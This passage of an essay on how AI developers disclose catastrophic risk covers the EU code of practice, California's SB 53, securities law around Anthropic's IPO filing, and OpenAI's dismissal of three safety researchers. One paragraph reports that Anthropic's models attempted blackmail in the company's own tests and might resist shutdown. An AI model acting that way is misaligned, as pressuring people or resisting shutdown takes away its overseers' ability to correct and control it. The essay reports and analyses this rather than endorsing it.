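The EU comes closest to requiring two numbers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of the worst harms from their most advanced models, though they may do so in words. They send the results to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore see probability estimates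 that are never published. Under SB 53, large developers also privately send California's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

Securities law could cost a developer the most. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material error or omission in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. American law protects many companies' forecasts, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Courts consider both the probability and the size of an uncertain event when deciding whether it is material, so even an unlikely catastrophe can be material.

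Federal courts have also allowed investors to sue companies that described a problem as hypothetical when it had already occurred. Anthropic wrote that its models "could" resist shutdown or resort to something like blackmail, although they had already attempted blackmail in the company's own tests. Anthropic had published those results, and its prospectus cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Investors would therefore find it hard to claim that the company had hidden the problem.

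These rules assume that the worst outcome for an investor is losing money. The State of AI, a website, made this point before the filing appeared and predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and lawsuits. Anthropic did write about lawsuits and insurance, but it also used the words "existential risks to humanity".

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders learn much of what they know about a developer's private fears from its employees, so it matters whether employees feel free to speak. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026).

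The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

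The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to control sensitive information, since details of how it monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring. But if researchers can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator might get them fired, they will probably have fewer such conversations.

California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who can act on it. This protection does not cover reports to journalists, the public, or outside evaluators such as METR.
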